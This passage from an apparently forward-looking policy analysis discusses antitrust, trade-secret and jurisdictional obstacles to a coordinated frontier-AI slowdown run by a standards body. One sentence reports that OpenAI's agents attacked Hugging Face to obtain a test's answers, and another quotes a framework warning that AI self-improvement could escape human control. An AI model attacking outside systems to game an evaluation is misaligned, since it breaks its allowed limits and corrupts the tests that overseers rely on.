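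Section 708 of the Defense Production Act may already offer a legal route for a slowdown agreement. It gives companies an antitrust defence for voluntary agreements made for national defence, if the government sponsors the agreement and the attorney general finds that nothing less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep a record. This would suit SAFA in many ways. But the government has mostly used the law to get more of something, such as medical supplies in the pandemic, and opponents would surely argue that it does not cover an agreement to produce less.

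Another law, from 2004, gives standards organisations milder protection. If they notify the government, courts must apply the rule of reason to their standards work and can award only actual damages rather than triple damages. The law does not protect the competitors who belong to the organisation, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would remain exposed.

Any exemption also has to be broad enough that cautious lawyers won't advise labs against joining, but not so broad that it could protect the kind of "cartel" that Gomez accuses the leading labs of forming. The exemption would have no force in Europe, where the Commission could treat a worldwide slowdown as a restriction of technical development, as it did in the diesel car case.

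Congress could avoid most of these difficulties by imposing the limit itself. If a statute required a 60-day wait, the labs would not need to agree on one among themselves. They could lobby for the statute together, and SAFA could help write its technical definitions. This is the main legal advantage of the SAFE AI Act's approach, but the approach depends on Congress acting in time.

### Keeping everyone's secrets

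Labs would also worry that their information could leak. Trade secret law protects information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, and sharing it under a strict confidentiality agreement does not normally forfeit that protection. If an evaluator leaked a training method, the lab could sue, but its competitors would still know the method, and the lab might never be able to prove where they had learned it.

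Government inspectors have an advantage in protecting a company's trade secrets, because a federal employee who discloses them without authority commits a crime and agencies can withhold them when someone requests their records. A private body would have to reproduce this protection by contract. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Commerce Department to create a secure process for handling verifiers' reports.

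The greater danger is putting several labs' secrets in one place. Suppose a lab has a 5% chance each year of having its most sensitive records stolen. If it sends copies to a standards body with the same 5% risk, the chance that at least one set is stolen rises to almost 10%. A single break-in at the body would also expose every member's records, so spies would have more reason to target it than any one lab.

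AI agents might also attack the standards body, which would hold a collection of secret tests. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to one test.

The body can avoid much of this risk by collecting very little. Logs, code and weights can stay on the lab's own systems, where evaluators read them. The body needs to keep only the hashes that labs file, the dates and the verdicts. But a lab could alter its records after the evaluators leave, so it should file hashes of its logs as well as its models.

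### American labs that do not join

SAFA's founders can bind only themselves by contract. Forcing other labs to join, for example by persuading cloud companies to stop serving them, would be legally risky because courts can treat a boycott organised by competitors as an antitrust violation.

A statute would reach American labs whether or not they joined the standards body. The July FRONTIER Act covers any developer in interstate or foreign commerce that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It also counts affiliates' revenue and spending, so a company could not escape coverage by splitting itself up.

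However, its heavier duties depend on revenue. A developer has to report internal risks only if it has earned more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. It needs a verifier only if it has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Ilya Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with the stated plan of releasing no product before superintelligence. A lab that kept to such a plan could train very powerful models with investors' money and never have to report how it used them. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order, but might not know that one was needed. A threshold based on spending or computing alone would cover such a lab.

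### Developers of open-weight models

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, the law can treat the developer like any other lab. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to open models above the same computing threshold as closed models. Under the FRONTIER Act, releasing the weights may count as a "substantial modification", which would require a new report on the model's risks.

After a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can still order it to stop distributing them, but can't retrieve the copies that people have already downloaded. Even if every frontier lab complies with a waiting period, researchers could use a downloaded model until the period for their own lab's model ends. The MPs' committee wants Britain to introduce stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

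The FRONTIER Act adds the computing used to modify a model to the computing used to train it originally. A small developer who spent a few hundred dollars adapting an open frontier model might therefore appear to have a frontier model of their own. The revenue tests would spare such developers most of the duties, but regulators would have to say clearly that they were not targeting them.

### Chinese labs

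Hassabis's plan covers Chinese labs too, and American law could require them to pass a test before selling to American customers. The FRONTIER Act's reference to foreign commerce suggests that it could also apply to such sales. But US officials could not enter a laboratory in Hangzhou to read its logs, and they would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets. The bill's definitions would probably not cover a model that a Chinese lab used only in China.

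The threat of exclusion from the US market is also weak against a lab that earns little there. If the lab publishes its weights, American users can obtain the model without buying anything from it.

Only the Chinese government could realistically inspect these labs. Its main rules on generative AI, from 2023, apply to services offered to the public and exempt research not offered to the public, so they leave much the same gap around internal models as the European rules do. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns that AI is showing signs of accelerating its own improvement, and that the speed and direction of that improvement could escape human control. The framework includes safety guidelines for research and development, but it makes innovation and development the first priority and, because it comes from a standards committee,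 has less force than a statute.

An American body could therefore bring Chinese labs into a slowdown only through an agreement between the two governments, with inspectors whom both sides accepted. Without one, SAFA's founders would have to decide how much of their lead they were willing to lose. A 14-day wait would shorten it only slightly, but a year-long cap on research might eliminate it.
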